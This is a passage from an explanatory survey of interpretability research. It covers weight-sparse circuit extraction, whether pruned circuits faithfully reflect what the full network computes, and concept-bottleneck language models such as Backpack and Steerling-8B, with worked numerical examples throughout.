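In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 with only about 68% of the weights in its blocks set to zero and no activation sparsity. The circuits were necessary for two of four tasks. On the other two, ablating the circuit did almost no harm or even improved performance. Sparse training this mild therefore does not guarantee usable circuits.

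Yan and colleagues ran this test for comparison with their own method, which starts with a finished dense model and approximates each weight matrix as a product of two sparse ones. After finetuning, the rewritten model had a loss of 3.44, against 3.45 for the sparsely trained model, and its circuits passed on all four tasks. Their method used 20.6 million tokens of text, compared with 2.9 billion for sparse training. At moderate sparsity, rewriting a dense model can therefore give circuits at least as good as those from sparse training. They did not test a model with 99.9% of its weights at zero.

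### Closing a quotation

Small circuits are useful only if people can understand them, so Gao and colleagues worked through three by hand, spending about a day on each. They chose tasks whose circuits looked simple.

The simplest circuit closes a string with the type of quotation mark that opened it. It relies on an attention head, the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens. The head computes a query, a key and a value for each token. It compares the current token's query with the keys of the tokens so far, uses a softmax to turn the results into shares of attention, and outputs the average of those tokens' values, weighted by the shares.

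In the first MLP layer, one neuron is positive for any opening quotation mark, and a second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key and the second's as its value. The query at the end of the string is roughly constant, so the head attends to the opening mark, where the key is large. It copies the type of that mark to the end of the string, which makes the matching mark more likely.

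For example, suppose the key is 1 at the opening mark and 0 at nine other tokens, and the query is 6. The opening mark receives e⁶/(e⁶ + 9), or 98%, of the attention. If its value is 1 for a double mark and −1 for a single one, and the other tokens have a value of 0, the head outputs 0.98 or −0.98, and the sign alone indicates which mark it was.

The complete circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges, few enough to draw in full. Some of its nodes keep the same meaning outside the task. Across the training data, the node that carries the head's output is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and close to zero elsewhere. Gao and colleagues picked this node as a good example, and others in the circuit have less clear meanings.

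### Counting brackets by averaging

In the second task, the model must end a flat Python list with `]` and a nested one with `]]`. The opening-bracket token writes to three channels of the residual stream, and an attention head combines these into one value that is high at every opening bracket. The head's query is close to zero and its keys are constant, so it attends to all tokens equally and averages this value over the context. It writes the average to a channel the researchers call "list depth".

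A second head turns this average into a yes-or-no decision. It uses the depth as its query and has an attention sink, a learned term that absorbs attention when no token matches well. The sink takes nearly all the attention when the depth is low, so the head outputs almost nothing, but when the depth is high enough, attention shifts to the tokens and the head makes `]]` more likely.

As described, the circuit measures the density of opening brackets in the context, which is only a stand-in for depth. Suppose each opening bracket counts as 1, every other token counts as 0, and the second head switches on above 0.15.

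| Context | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | `]` |
| Nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | `]]` |
| Longer nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | `]` |
| Flat list after a stray bracket | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | `]]` |

The last two predictions are wrong. In the longer list, the extra tokens dilute the average to about that of a flat list. In the final row, an unmatched bracket earlier in the file, such as one in a comment, raises the average too far.

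Gao and colleagues found both failures in the unpruned model. It closed long nested lists with a single bracket, and its errors tracked the fall in the depth channel's value. A comment containing stray brackets made it close a flat list with two. These results are better evidence for the explanation than the ablations are, because the researchers predicted the failures from the circuit before observing them. Similarly capable dense models also failed on long lists.

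The published circuit is a simplified version of the one the search found. In the original, another attention layer also writes to the depth channel, apparently to amplify the first head's output, and a final MLP layer processes the second head's output. The researchers removed both layers and rescaled two nodes to compensate. Rescaling can hide superposition, so they checked whether the removed parts were redundant. When they replaced the extra attention layer's contribution with a multiple of the first head's output, the pretraining loss rose by 0.0007 nats per token, compared with 0.004 when they deleted the contribution. The simplification therefore captures a little over 80% of the contribution's effect on the loss. A similar check on the final MLP layer gave nearly 80%.

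### What remained hard to read

The third circuit tracks whether a variable named `current` is a set or a string. When the code creates the variable, one attention head copies its name onto the token that shows its type. When the name appears again, a later head uses the name to find that token and retrieve the type. Gao and colleagues consider this explanation partial because the circuit doesn't divide neatly into parts with one meaning each.

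All three explanations started from a task. Someone reading a model without first choosing a task would have to follow a part's connections wherever they lead. The researchers therefore counted all the connections between the parts they had explained and the rest of the network.

| Circuit | Parts explained | Edges to the rest of the network |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation marks | 4 | 41 |
| Variable type | 7 | 100 |
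| Brackets | 6 | 283 |

The quotation circuit uses 9 of its 41 edges, and the researchers think someone could have found it without knowing the task. They doubt this for the other two circuits. A circuit small enough to draw can still be hard to find in the network around it. The parts they left out of the bracket circuit, 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, have another 1,217 edges.

In more complex tasks, the models still spread concepts over several nodes that also have other functions, though much less than dense models do. Gao and colleagues suggest this may be because a little superposition within small groups of nodes is efficient, or because the models are too narrow, with thousands of units where the tools that extract features from dense models often use millions. OpenAI acknowledges in its summary that large parts of the models' computation remain unexplained. The paper's version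 for the 2026 machine learning conference ICML still lists scaling beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights as a challenge, as does *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026.

A node with one clear subject can still be hard to explain if it matters how strongly the node activates. The depth channel has different levels outside a list, inside a flat list and inside a nested one, so knowing that it is active isn't enough. Some attention keys grow steadily through the text, which makes the head favour recent tokens. To find out how common this is, Gao and colleagues forced every node in a circuit to take one of only two values. Many circuits still worked. Models tended to tolerate the change better when they were wider with the same number of nonzero weights, but also when they had more nonzero weights at the same width. The results were noisy, but they suggest that a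 stricter limit on nonzero weights makes circuits smaller while leaving more of the information in how strongly each node activates.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim applied their test of single weights to one of OpenAI's released sparse models, without choosing a task first. Of the nonzero weights they sampled, 15.0% had a short rule that reliably predicted when the weight mattered, compared with 0.4% in Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model trained on general text. One weight in the sparse model mattered almost only at the Python keywords "import" and "from". The percentages depend on which language model writes the rules, with differences of up to about 30 percentage points on a less strict version of the test, but the sparse models always scored higher than the dense ones.

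The test also showed that a unit's label can miss finer structure. One neuron in the OpenAI model responds mostly to numbers, and a person looking at its activations would call it a digit detector. It has nine nonzero incoming weights, and the test produced a separate rule for each. Some weights matter for single digits, others for numbers with two or three digits.

A readable weight can still score low. The rules are short pieces of code that check a token and its close neighbours, and none of them tracked whether the text was inside an open string. The output node of the quotation circuit represents this, so a weight connected to such a node could fail the test even though a person can say what the weight is for.

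## Do small circuits show what the network computes?

A search for a small circuit checks whether the nodes it keeps give the right answers. Those nodes could reach the answers by a method the full network does not use, in which case studying the circuit would not explain how the network works. This also affects comparisons of circuit size, because a search that can change the mechanism can find smaller circuits than one that must preserve it.

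### The same outputs by another route

*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025), which Olah calls a very preliminary note, gives an example small enough to check by hand. The original network outputs the absolute value of each number in a list, using two ReLU units per number: |*x*| = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*). Olah trained a transcoder, a sparse substitute for a layer, to reproduce these outputs with as few active features as possible. On random inputs, it learned almost exactly the original units. When one input, with 1 in the first three positions and 0 elsewhere, made up about 5% of the training data, the transcoder learned an extra feature that detects this input and produces all three 1s at once.

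The original network has no feature that memorises the repeated input. The sparsity penalty favours adding one because the original method needs three active features for this input, while memorising needs only one. Suppose the extra feature computes ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃ − 2) and writes the result to the first three outputs, while the other features are inactive. This gives exactly the right output for the repeated input, (1, 1, 1), as the original method does, but the two mechanisms differ on nearby inputs. For (0.9, 1, 1), the correct output is (0.9, 1, 1), but the extra feature gives (0.9, 0.9, 0.9).

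Memorisation increased with repetition and with the strength of the penalty. Olah mostly removed the memorisation by also training the transcoder to match how each output responds to a small change in each input. In the original network, changing *x*₁ affects only the first output, so this extra loss penalises a feature that makes all three outputs change together.

A pruned circuit can also have this problem, even though all its parts come from the network. Removing the other parts changes the inputs to the remaining ones, so they can start computing something else.

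### Circuits that the search created

*Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* tests whether this happens in practice. Drori used two-layer sparse models trained on simple stories and closely followed Gao and colleagues' pruning procedure, but set removed nodes to zero instead of to their averages. Zeroing them usually gave much smaller circuits.

The first test was a nonsense task. Normally, "when leo ran to the beach," should continue with "he", and the same prompt with a girl's name should continue with "she". Drori changed the target to "is" for male names and "when" for female ones. Sentences in stories don't continue this way, but in a model trained on stories, the search still found about 30 nodes that performed the task with a loss below 0.05, which corresponds to a probability of about 95% for the target word. The normal pronoun task needed about 10 nodes.

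The search can do this because choosing nodes is a kind of training. There are about 10⁸⁷ ways to choose 30 nodes from 10,000, and some of those sets will compute things that the full network does not. Drori cites earlier studies that found subsets of randomly weighted networks that did well on image tasks.

Dense networks have the same problem. In an ordinary image transformer, Zhang searched for circuits that treat images of one class as if they belonged to another, unrelated class. These circuits reached 92.9% accuracy on new images using 19.0% of the nodes, so the search can build a simple new rule from existing features. When Zhang assigned the labels at random, accuracy on new images stayed near chance, at 52.5%. In a transformer that had lost 90% of its weights, circuits trained on the correct labels outperformed the network itself, recognising their class 90.4% of the time compared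 with 82.6%.

Drori's circuit for the sensible pronoun task leaves out an important step, which is how the model finds the name. In the full model, an attention head attends from the last token back to the name. The circuit contains no query or key nodes for this head, so the head attends to every token equally. The circuit still works because the value nodes it keeps respond strongly to names and hardly at all to other words, so an average over the whole prompt contains little except the name.

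Some nodes also behave differently in the circuit than in the full model. In a second task, the model completes prompts such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" with "him" or "her". In the circuit, one node is positive at the end of the prompt only if the first name in the prompt is female, and it suppresses "him". In the full model, its value there does not depend on that name. In a third task, a node detects questions when the circuit runs alone but not in the full model. These examples are strong evidence because they compare the same node on the same text, with and without the rest of the network.

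The last test used the fact that two rules can solve the second task. One rule gives the pronoun that matches the first name's gender, and the other gives the pronoun opposite to the second name's gender. Drori pruned using only prompts with one male and one female name, so both rules gave the same answer.

| Prompt | Match the first name | Opposite of the second name |
|---|---|---|
| when leo went to the shop, mia urged | him | him |
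| when leo went to the shop, peter urged | him | her |

The full model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 89% on mixed pairs and 81% on same-gender pairs, so it must mostly match the pronoun to the first name. Drori repeated the pruning 100 times with different random starting points and data orders, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits gave the correct pronoun almost no probability on same-gender pairs, as the second rule would. The full model may use the second rule a little, which would fit its lower score on same-gender pairs. In that case, those pruning runs isolated a minor part of the model's computation, which a reader would mistake for the whole.

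Gao and colleagues' necessity test only partly protects against such errors, because a node can be necessary and still play a different role in the full network than in the circuit. Their successful predictions from the bracket circuit are stronger evidence.

Setting nodes to zero may have made the problem worse. Drori suspects that setting them to their average values might have given more faithful but larger circuits, with about 100 nodes for matching a pronoun to a name. A researcher who replied to the post had usually found that averages gave smaller circuits.

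A commenter on *transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* points out that the replacement value also affects what the circuit has to do. If every prompt in a set calls for a name, replacing nodes with their averages over that set preserves the general signal to output a name, so the circuit only has to choose the right name. Replacing them with zeros removes that signal, so the circuit has to produce it too.

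### How normalisation lets a few nodes replace many

A transformer's final normalisation step divides the residual stream by its overall size, so the prediction depends mainly on the stream's direction. Suppose ten nodes each add 1 in the direction that favours the correct word, and the other nodes add activity with a combined length of 100 in unrelated directions. The total length is about 100.5, so the share in the correct direction is 10/100.5, or 0.10. If a circuit keeps one of the ten nodes and unrelated activity of length 5, the share is 1/5.1, or 0.20. The one node in the circuit favours the correct word about twice as strongly as all ten did in the full network, because pruning removed most of the unrelated activity.

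Drori found that the vector entering this step was indeed smaller in pruned models. To prevent the amplification, Drori recorded the size of the full model's activations on each input and made the pruned model divide by those sizes instead. Circuits then had to be much larger to reach the same loss, so the original circuits had been small partly because of rescaling. But preventing the amplification did not reliably make circuits faithful. More of them handled same-gender pairs correctly in one model, and fewer did in a smaller model. Drori used one set of search settings for all 100 runs on each model, so a lucky or unlucky choice of settings could explain the difference.

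When Zhang applied this fix using exactly the full network's scale, training became unstable and nine circuits ended up with no nodes. Zhang therefore divided by whichever was larger, the full network's scale or the circuit's own, which prevents amplification but allows shrinking. This choice can reverse a comparison. With the limit, circuits in a network pruned to 90% were 0.29 percentage points larger than those in the dense one, but without it they appeared 2.32 points smaller. Neither difference was statistically clear, but a less careful researcher could have reported the second as a small gain in readability.

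We therefore don't yet know whether sparse models still have smaller circuits when the search must preserve the mechanism, and Drori proposes repeating the comparison with a better search. The circuits that Gao and colleagues' search found were sixteen times smaller in sparse models, but the mechanisms themselves may differ in size by more or less than that.

### Letting an adversary choose what to remove

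Removing many nodes at once can also hide errors, because the nodes' effects can cancel. If one node raises the score of the correct word by 3 and another lowers it by 3, removing both leaves the score unchanged. The search can then leave both out of the circuit even though each one affects the score. Removing only the first would lower the score by 3 and reveal the mistake.

A reply to Drori's post therefore proposes a stricter test. The researcher chooses which nodes to keep, and an optimiser then searches the other nodes for the combination whose removal raises the loss most. A faithful circuit should keep working whichever of those nodes are removed. According to the reply, this test also makes it unnecessary to fix the normalisation, presumably because the optimiser can leave the unrelated activity in place. The optimiser has to remove the same combination for a whole batch of inputs,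 because otherwise it could break even a faithful circuit by exploiting random noise in each input.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to an ordinary language model with 67 million parameters. It expresses each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces, each of which reads one direction and writes another. A second network estimates which pieces matter at each token, and training requires the rest to be removable in any combination, fully or partly. About 205 of the roughly 10,000 pieces in use matter at a typical token.

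Bushnaq and colleagues measured how far the predictions moved from the original model's using KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. The divergence was 0.83 when the adversary had 20 optimisation steps to choose what to remove, 3.84 with 80 steps, and 40.2 with 320. They conclude that the decomposition is not at all robust to a long search, but argue that complete robustness would not necessarily be desirable. A researcher using this test must therefore decide how strong an adversary a good explanation should withstand.

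Circuits can also be tested on inputs chosen to make them fail. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) searches for the inputs on which a circuit's output differs most from the full model's. It examined three published circuits from ordinary language models, and two failed to behave like the full model. One of those two was for the names task on which Drori's pronoun task is based.

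Claims that two networks share a circuit also depend on the method used. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained dense and weight-sparse transformers to predict steps in simple logical proofs. When they compared groups of connections, the circuits of different networks overlapped little, sometimes barely more than chance. The overlap was high when they compared the ten top-ranked attention heads, but much of it came from the rule for breaking ties between equally ranked heads, and it fell sharply when they broke ties at random.

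Sheng and Fu also found evidence that circuits can identify parts with a specific job. In a sparse model, they ablated the nodes that were in the circuit for proofs combining several rules but not in the circuits for the single rules. Accuracy fell on the combined proofs but stayed mostly intact on the simple ones.

### Testing one weight at a time

Drori criticises only the pruning method and says the results have little bearing on whether sparse training itself is promising. Judging sparse training requires a test that does not depend on pruning. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim test a network by removing a single weight and leaving the rest running, so the result can't depend on many removed parts cancelling out, and normalisation has little to compensate for.

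To score a language model's rule for when the weight matters, the researchers measure four losses: *L*₀ for the intact network, *L*_off with the weight removed everywhere, *L*_rule with the weight active only where the rule applies, and *L*_rest with the weight active only where it does not. Two scores follow:

recovery = 1 − (*L*_rule − *L*₀) / (*L*_off − *L*₀)

inverse = 1 − (*L*_rest − *L*₀) / (*L*_off − *L*₀)

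Suppose removing the weight raises the loss from 2.000 to 2.010. Keeping the weight active only where the rule applies gives a loss of 2.001, which undoes 0.9 of the increase (the recovery). Keeping it active only elsewhere gives 2.008, which undoes 0.2 (the inverse). The rule's score is the lower of recovery and 1 − inverse, here 0.8, and a rule needs at least 0.75 to pass. A rule that always applied would score perfectly without explaining anything, so the researchers reject rules that cover more than half of the text. A rule that covered a random half would score about 0.5 and fail.

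The table gives the percentage of sampled nonzero weights that passed on the text used to write the rules, on one new sample, and reliably across ten new samples.

| Model | Same text | New text | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model, code | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Drori's sparse model, stories | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Drori's dense model, stories | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70m, dense, general text | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

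Drori's two models allow the fairest comparison because they were trained on the same stories. The other two models differ in their training text as well as their sparsity, and code may be easier to describe with short rules. In Pythia, 47% of the variation in scores between weights persisted when the researchers changed the text sample, compared with 85% to 90% in the sparse models.

Part of the gap arises because individual weights have larger effects in a sparse network. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights whose removal changed the loss by at least 0.0001 passed the strictest test. The dense models had very few weights with effects that large. A network that spreads each function over thousands of weights will fail this test even if it would be readable when divided into other parts, such as those Bushnaq and colleagues extract.

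The scores also depend on how much context the rules can use. For one weight in the quotation circuit, which stops the model from closing a string too early, the best rule scored −0.98 when rules could use only the current token and 0.83 when they could use tokens up to eight positions back.

The pass rates are better evidence for sparse training than small circuits are, but Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim acknowledge that their rules predict only when a weight matters, not what it computes. Removing weights one at a time can also make two weights that do the same job both look unimportant, because removing either one may have no effect.

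### Sparse after training or sparse throughout

Pruning a trained network takes much less compute than training a sparse one, so it would be useful if it made networks equally readable. Zhang's image transformers show that pruning can make the weights more modular without simplifying the network's decisions. Zhang divided the units in each MLP block into groups with strong connections inside and weak ones between, then measured how much more cleanly the block split than copies with shuffled weights. This modularity score rose from 0.27 in the dense network to 0.54 with 70% of the weights removed and 1.03 with 90% removed. Much of the increase came from the positions of the zeros, since the scores were only 0.33 at 70% and 0.48 at 90% when the comparison copies kept the zeros in place and shuffled only the remaining weights.

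The circuits for recognising a class did not shrink along with this. Zhang compared circuits that reproduced their own network's decisions equally well, after correcting for chance agreement. The correction matters because a heavily pruned network rarely predicts any given class, so a circuit that usually outputs "no" will often agree with it. Without the correction, circuits in one network pruned to 90% seemed to need only 14.2% of the nodes. With it, they needed 15.9%, compared with 15.0% for the dense network.

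Zhang finetuned the network after pruning it and, as a control, finetuned the dense network in the same way. The modularity score stayed at 0.27 in the control, so pruning caused the increase. Finetuning alone also enlarged the circuits slightly, by 0.24 percentage points of the nodes, and pruning to 70% enlarged them by another 0.58 points.

Finetuning made single neurons less selective, and pruning undid a little of that loss. Zhang scored how well a neuron's activation separates one class from the others, from 0.5 for chance to 1 for perfect separation. The average was 0.853 in the original network, 0.773 in the control, which was finetuned without pruning, and 0.791 in the network pruned to 70% and finetuned. Without the control, the drop from 0.853 to 0.791 would look like an effect of pruning. Across neurons, learned features and heat maps of important pixels, finetuning alone had at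 least as large an effect as pruning to 70% in 10 of 14 comparisons.

Pruned networks are also more fragile. When Zhang replaced a random tenth of the nodes with their averages, the dense network kept 76% of its accuracy, while networks pruned to 90% kept 1% or 2%. A fragile network may need a larger circuit to withstand the ablation. To check this, Zhang replaced nodes with their activations on other images instead of averages. Circuits in a network pruned to 70% were still larger than the dense network's, but at 90% there was no clear difference. Pruning did not clearly reduce circuit size in either version of the test.

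Zhang has unusually direct evidence that these circuits capture something the network depends on. Removing 70% of the weights without finetuning cut accuracy on American alligators from 92% to 48%. Restoring only removed weights in the dense network's alligator circuit brought accuracy back to 92%. Across 100 classes, such repairs reversed 93% of the drop in the correct class's log-probability, while restoring about as many weights elsewhere reversed at most 42%. The search for the circuits never used the effects of removing these weights, so the circuits could not have been fitted to this test. The test shows which weights the network relies on for each class, but not which algorithm it uses.

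Zhang also suspects that pruning comes too late to reorganise a network's computation, and suggests training the same image transformer with sparse weights from the start. This would test the idea without the differences in task and extraction method that complicate a comparison with Gao and colleagues' models.

Sparsity added after training can still help if it comes with new units. Yan and colleagues' factorisation method creates new units between each pair of sparse matrices. When they replaced one matrix at a time in models of up to 27 billion parameters, their method needed fewer connections and units than transcoders did to reach the same sufficiency and necessity scores. Exact factorisations with dense connections did not give the same advantage, so the sparse connections mattered as well as the new units. Yan and colleagues also choose their circuits by estimating each unit's effect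 on the answer instead of training a mask to minimise the loss. Drori expects circuits chosen without directly minimising the loss to be more faithful, but adds that someone still needs to check this.

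## Concept layers inside language models

A set of 112 concepts can supply most of the information a classifier needs to choose among 200 bird species. A language model has to choose each token from a vocabulary of tens of thousands, in text on any subject. Knowing that a passage is about football does not determine whether the next word is "the" or "scored". The choice also depends on grammar, facts and names that appeared earlier, which a list of topics does not cover. Designers who want fluent text therefore usually add a second path for information the named concepts leave out, so the concepts explain only part of each prediction.

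A narrow concept layer can work for classification. In *Concept Layers*, Bidusa and Markovitch (2025) added one to a small model that represents a text as a vector of 384 numbers. The layer measures how similar this vector is to each of 100 concept vectors and rebuilds it from those similarities alone, so the result keeps at most 100 of the 384 dimensions. They then retrained the later layers to compensate. On a set of news articles, classifiers were 91.8% accurate with the layer and 91.6% without it, and the two agreed on 95.6% of articles. However, sorting news into four topics requires at most two bits of information, which 100 dimensions can carry regardless of how they are labeled.

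### Word senses and side paths

Backpack models avoid choosing concepts in advance. In *Backpack Language Models* (2023), Hewitt and colleagues give each word in the vocabulary several "sense vectors", which stay the same in every context. An ordinary transformer processes the whole text and gives each sense of each word a weight. The model adds up the weighted vectors and uses the sum to score every possible next token. In the notation of *Character-level Chinese Backpack Language Models* (2023), the sum at position *i* is

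*o*ᵢ = Σⱼ Σₗ αₗᵢⱼ *C*(*x*ⱼ)ₗ

where *C*(*x*ⱼ)ₗ is sense *l* of word *j* and the weights α are never negative. Suppose one sense of "bank" adds 2 to the score of "loan" and another adds 3 to the score of "river". If the context gives them weights of 0.9 and 0.1, "bank" adds 1.8 to "loan" and 0.3 to "river".

The design makes each word's contribution readable, and editing a sense vector once changes that contribution everywhere. However, someone has to study which tokens each sense favours before naming it. The transformer that sets the weights is also as hard to understand as any other, and it does the hardest part of the computation, deciding which contributions matter. Hewitt and colleagues' 170-million-parameter model, which used a 124-million-parameter transformer for the weights, matched the loss of an ordinary 124-million-parameter model.

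In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024), Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues instead build models with a layer of neurons for a small set of named concepts, such as sport and business for news, and an unlabelled path beside it. Training takes about as long as finetuning Llama3-8B, an ordinary language model. They steer the text by setting one concept neuron to a high value, then check whether the topic changes to match.

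In a version without adversarial training, steering worked hardly better than chance. Gao and colleagues explain in their survey of readable language models that this training removes information about the concepts from the unlabelled path. Without it, the path can also carry information about sport, which would explain why changing the sport neuron had so little effect.

### A list of 33,732 concepts

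Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable models, tried a much longer list. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's 8-billion-parameter model, Steerling-8B. Steerling is a diffusion language model, trained to restore masked tokens. It writes in blocks of 64 tokens and can fill in each block in any order. The team chose this design partly because a concept usually spans a phrase rather than a single token.

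The team found no existing list of concepts broad enough for general text, so they built one. A language model tagged 44 million short passages, which produced 14 million distinct tags. The team grouped the tags into clusters, discarded the incoherent ones, had a language model name the rest, and merged near-duplicates. Nearly all of the resulting 33,732 concepts are topics, but about 80 describe tone. A smaller model then used the list to label 11 billion passages of training text.

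To test the names, Madsen and colleagues showed people the words most characteristic of a concept's passages. People found a recognisable concept in 55% of cases and judged the words incoherent or noisy in 17%. In a blind comparison of names for 34 concepts, they rated the list's names 3.98 out of 5 for fit, names written by other people 3.50, and names of similar but different concepts 2.72. The names therefore describe the words reasonably well, though some sets of words have no clear subject.

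The labels on individual passages, from which Steerling learned its concepts, are weaker. A language model rated how strongly the assigned concepts were present in new passages, and the average was 2.94 out of 5, where 3 means moderately present.

### Dividing a score into three parts

Like the prototype model PRISM, Steerling splits the final hidden vector *h* into parts before the output layer gives each token *y* its score, *h*·*W*ᵧ:

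h̄ = k̂ + û + ε

A small network called the known head gives each named concept an activation *k*ᵢ between 0 and 1. The known part is k̂ = Σ *k*ᵢ*K*ᵢ, where *K*ᵢ is a vector the model learns for concept *i*. The unknown head does the same for 101,196 concepts that have no labels, which gives û. The residual is whatever remains, ε = *h* − k̂ − û. Since the output layer is linear, the score divides in the same way:

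ℓᵧ = k̂·*W*ᵧ + û·*W*ᵧ + ε·*W*ᵧ

Suppose *h* = (2, 1) and the token "goal" has the output vector (2, −1), so its score is 4 − 1 = 3. The named concept "sport" has an activation of 0.9 and the vector (1, 0), so k̂ = (0.9, 0). An unknown concept has an activation of 0.5 and the vector (1, 1), so û = (0.5, 0.5). The residual is *h* − k̂ − û = (0.6, 0.5). The dot product of each part with (2, −1) is 1.8 for "sport", 0.5 for the unknown concept and 0.7 for the residual, which add up to 3.

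Madsen and colleagues argue that this design avoids superposition because every concept has its own vector. But the model has 134,928 concept vectors in a space of 4,096 dimensions, so they must overlap. The unknown concepts are packed most tightly, because the team saves memory by building all 101,196 unknown-concept vectors from 256 shared directions. With this design, researchers still don't have to find the directions afterwards. Later training reduces interference by limiting each position to at most 32 named and 128 unknown concepts.

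### Why the layer is not a narrow channel

Putting the definition of the residual into the first equation gives

h̄ = k̂ + û + (*h* − k̂ − û) = *h*

The output layer therefore receives exactly the vector it would receive without the concept layer. This identity, which Madsen and colleagues point out in an appendix, holds for any concept vectors, including useless ones. The table repeats the example with the vector for "sport" changed from (1, 0) to (0, 1).

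| Vector for "sport" | Named | Unknown | Residual | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 3.0 |
| (0, 1) | −0.9 | 0.5 | 3.4 | 3.0 |

With the second vector, "sport" counts against the word "goal", and the residual makes up the difference. Both divisions are exact, so an exact division is not evidence that a concept's vector means what its name suggests.

The identity also limits how much the layer can affect what the model learns. If the activation of "sport" rises, k̂ grows and the residual ε shrinks by the same amount, so the prediction and its loss stay the same. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) describes an earlier version of the design that used h̄ = k̂ + û, so the output layer received only what the two heads could rebuild. The later version includes the residual because a small test model performed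 clearly worse without it.

When the residual is kept, as in PRISM, any effect on learning must come from additions to the training process. One is dropout, which randomly removes parts of the residual. Without any residual, the score of "goal" would be 2.3 in the table's first row and −0.4 in its second. The correct score is 3, so the first vector now gives the lower prediction loss. The dropout rate was 0.1 in pretraining and 0.3 in the next stage, which Madsen and colleagues call mid-training.

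Training also sometimes replaces the predicted named concepts with the labelled ones. The labelled version, k̂*, is the sum of the vectors for all concepts on the passage's label list. If training keeps the residual calculated from the predicted concepts, the output layer receives *h* + k̂* − k̂. The concept vectors then affect the prediction, so the prediction loss can adjust them. If training recalculates the residual after the swap, the change cancels out except where dropout prevents this. The paper's equations don't show which residual training uses.

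The swap seems to matter a great deal. In test models with about 1.5 billion parameters, Madsen and colleagues either kept swapping in labels half of the time or phased the swaps out. Prediction quality was the same. A language model also rated, from 1 to 5, how well the tokens favoured by each concept's vector matched the concept's name. The average rating reached about 3.7 with continued swaps but stalled near 2.6 when they were phased out. Both versions had the same loss for detecting concepts, so learning to detect "sport" was not enough to give it a vector that favours sporting words.

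### What the three added losses do

The concept loss trains the known head to match the labels, which apply to whole passages. If *k*ₜ is a concept's activation at token *t*, the model estimates the chance that the concept appears somewhere in the passage as

1 − Πₜ (1 − *k*ₜ)

taken over the masked tokens. Activations of 0.5, 0.2 and 0 give 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.6. The loss compares this with the label, so it doesn't teach the model where in the passage the concept belongs. A passage with 150 masked tokens, each with an activation of only 0.01, already reaches 0.78.

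The concept loss also treats a concept as absent when its label is missing. Madsen and colleagues elsewhere treat missing labels as unknown, and their labelling model can assign only a limited number of concepts to each passage. The loss may therefore penalise some correct activations.

The reconstruction loss trains the unknown head to supply what the labelled concepts leave out. It is the squared distance between û and the target *h* − k̂*. If û equalled this target exactly, the residual would be k̂* − k̂, the known head's error. For example, if the known head misses "sport" in a match report, the sport direction remains in the residual and still raises the score of "goal", but "sport" does not appear in the explanation.

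The independence loss penalises covariance between the known and unknown parts, to stop them from storing the same information. Madsen and colleagues chose this measure because the output is a linear sum of the parts. However, two quantities can have zero covariance and still be closely related. If one takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often and the other is its square, their covariance is zero, but you can always tell from the second whether the first is zero. The unknown part could therefore still carry information about named concepts. The loss also depends on scale, so halving every number in û cuts it to a quarter without making the parts any more independent.

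In pretraining, the reconstruction and independence losses adjust only the unknown head. The concept loss is the only one of the three that changes the transformer itself. To that extent, Steerling resembles the bird classifier that learned concepts as a side task without having to use them for its answer. (Mid-training adds an independence term for the residual.)

### How much of a prediction the names carry

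Madsen and colleagues measure "concept contribution" as the share of a token's score that comes from the concepts:

(|k̂·*W*ᵧ| + |û·*W*ᵧ|) / (|k̂·*W*ᵧ| + |û·*W*ᵧ| + |ε·*W*ᵧ|)

In the first row of the table, this is 2.3/3.0, or 77%. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), the post announcing the model's release, reports an average of over 84% on text the model had not trained on. But the formula counts unknown concepts in full. If named concepts supplied 5% of the total and unknown ones 80%, the result would still be 85%. Neither text reports the named concepts' share separately, so readers cannot tell from the 84% how much of a prediction those concepts explain.

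The formula has two other weaknesses. It adds absolute values, so contributions that cancel still count. If the known part adds 5 to a score, the unknown part subtracts 5 and the residual adds 3, the concepts have no net effect but account for 77% of the measured total. It is also applied to one token's score at a time, while probabilities depend on the differences between scores. If the unknown part added 5 to every token's score, the probabilities would not change, but the measured contribution could rise.

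Steerling's concept loss of 0.002, averaged over all 33,732 concepts, is hard to interpret as a measure of detection. In a test by Madsen and colleagues, the labelling model assigned about eight concepts to each passage. A model that ignored the text and gave every concept a probability of 8/33,732 would score about 0.0022, almost the same. The AUC of 96.2% that Guide Labs reports for detecting named concepts in new text is better evidence, and shows that the known head distinguishes passages with a concept from those without it, at least as the labels define them.

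For the third measure, a language model rates how well a concept's name matches the tokens its vector favours, as in the label-swapping test. Steerling averaged 3.73 out of 5 after pretraining. The same language model named the concepts, so its ratings may be biased towards its own interpretation of the names. The measure also covers only the concept's vector, not when or how strongly Steerling uses it.

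### Steering with a concept's own vector

If the model uses a concept's vector to write about that concept, adding the vector should change the text. Madsen and colleagues scale *K*ᵢ to a standard length and add it to the hidden vector at every masked position, from a chosen layer onward. They set the strength separately for each concept, so that the vector's largest direct effect on any token's score is the same for every concept.

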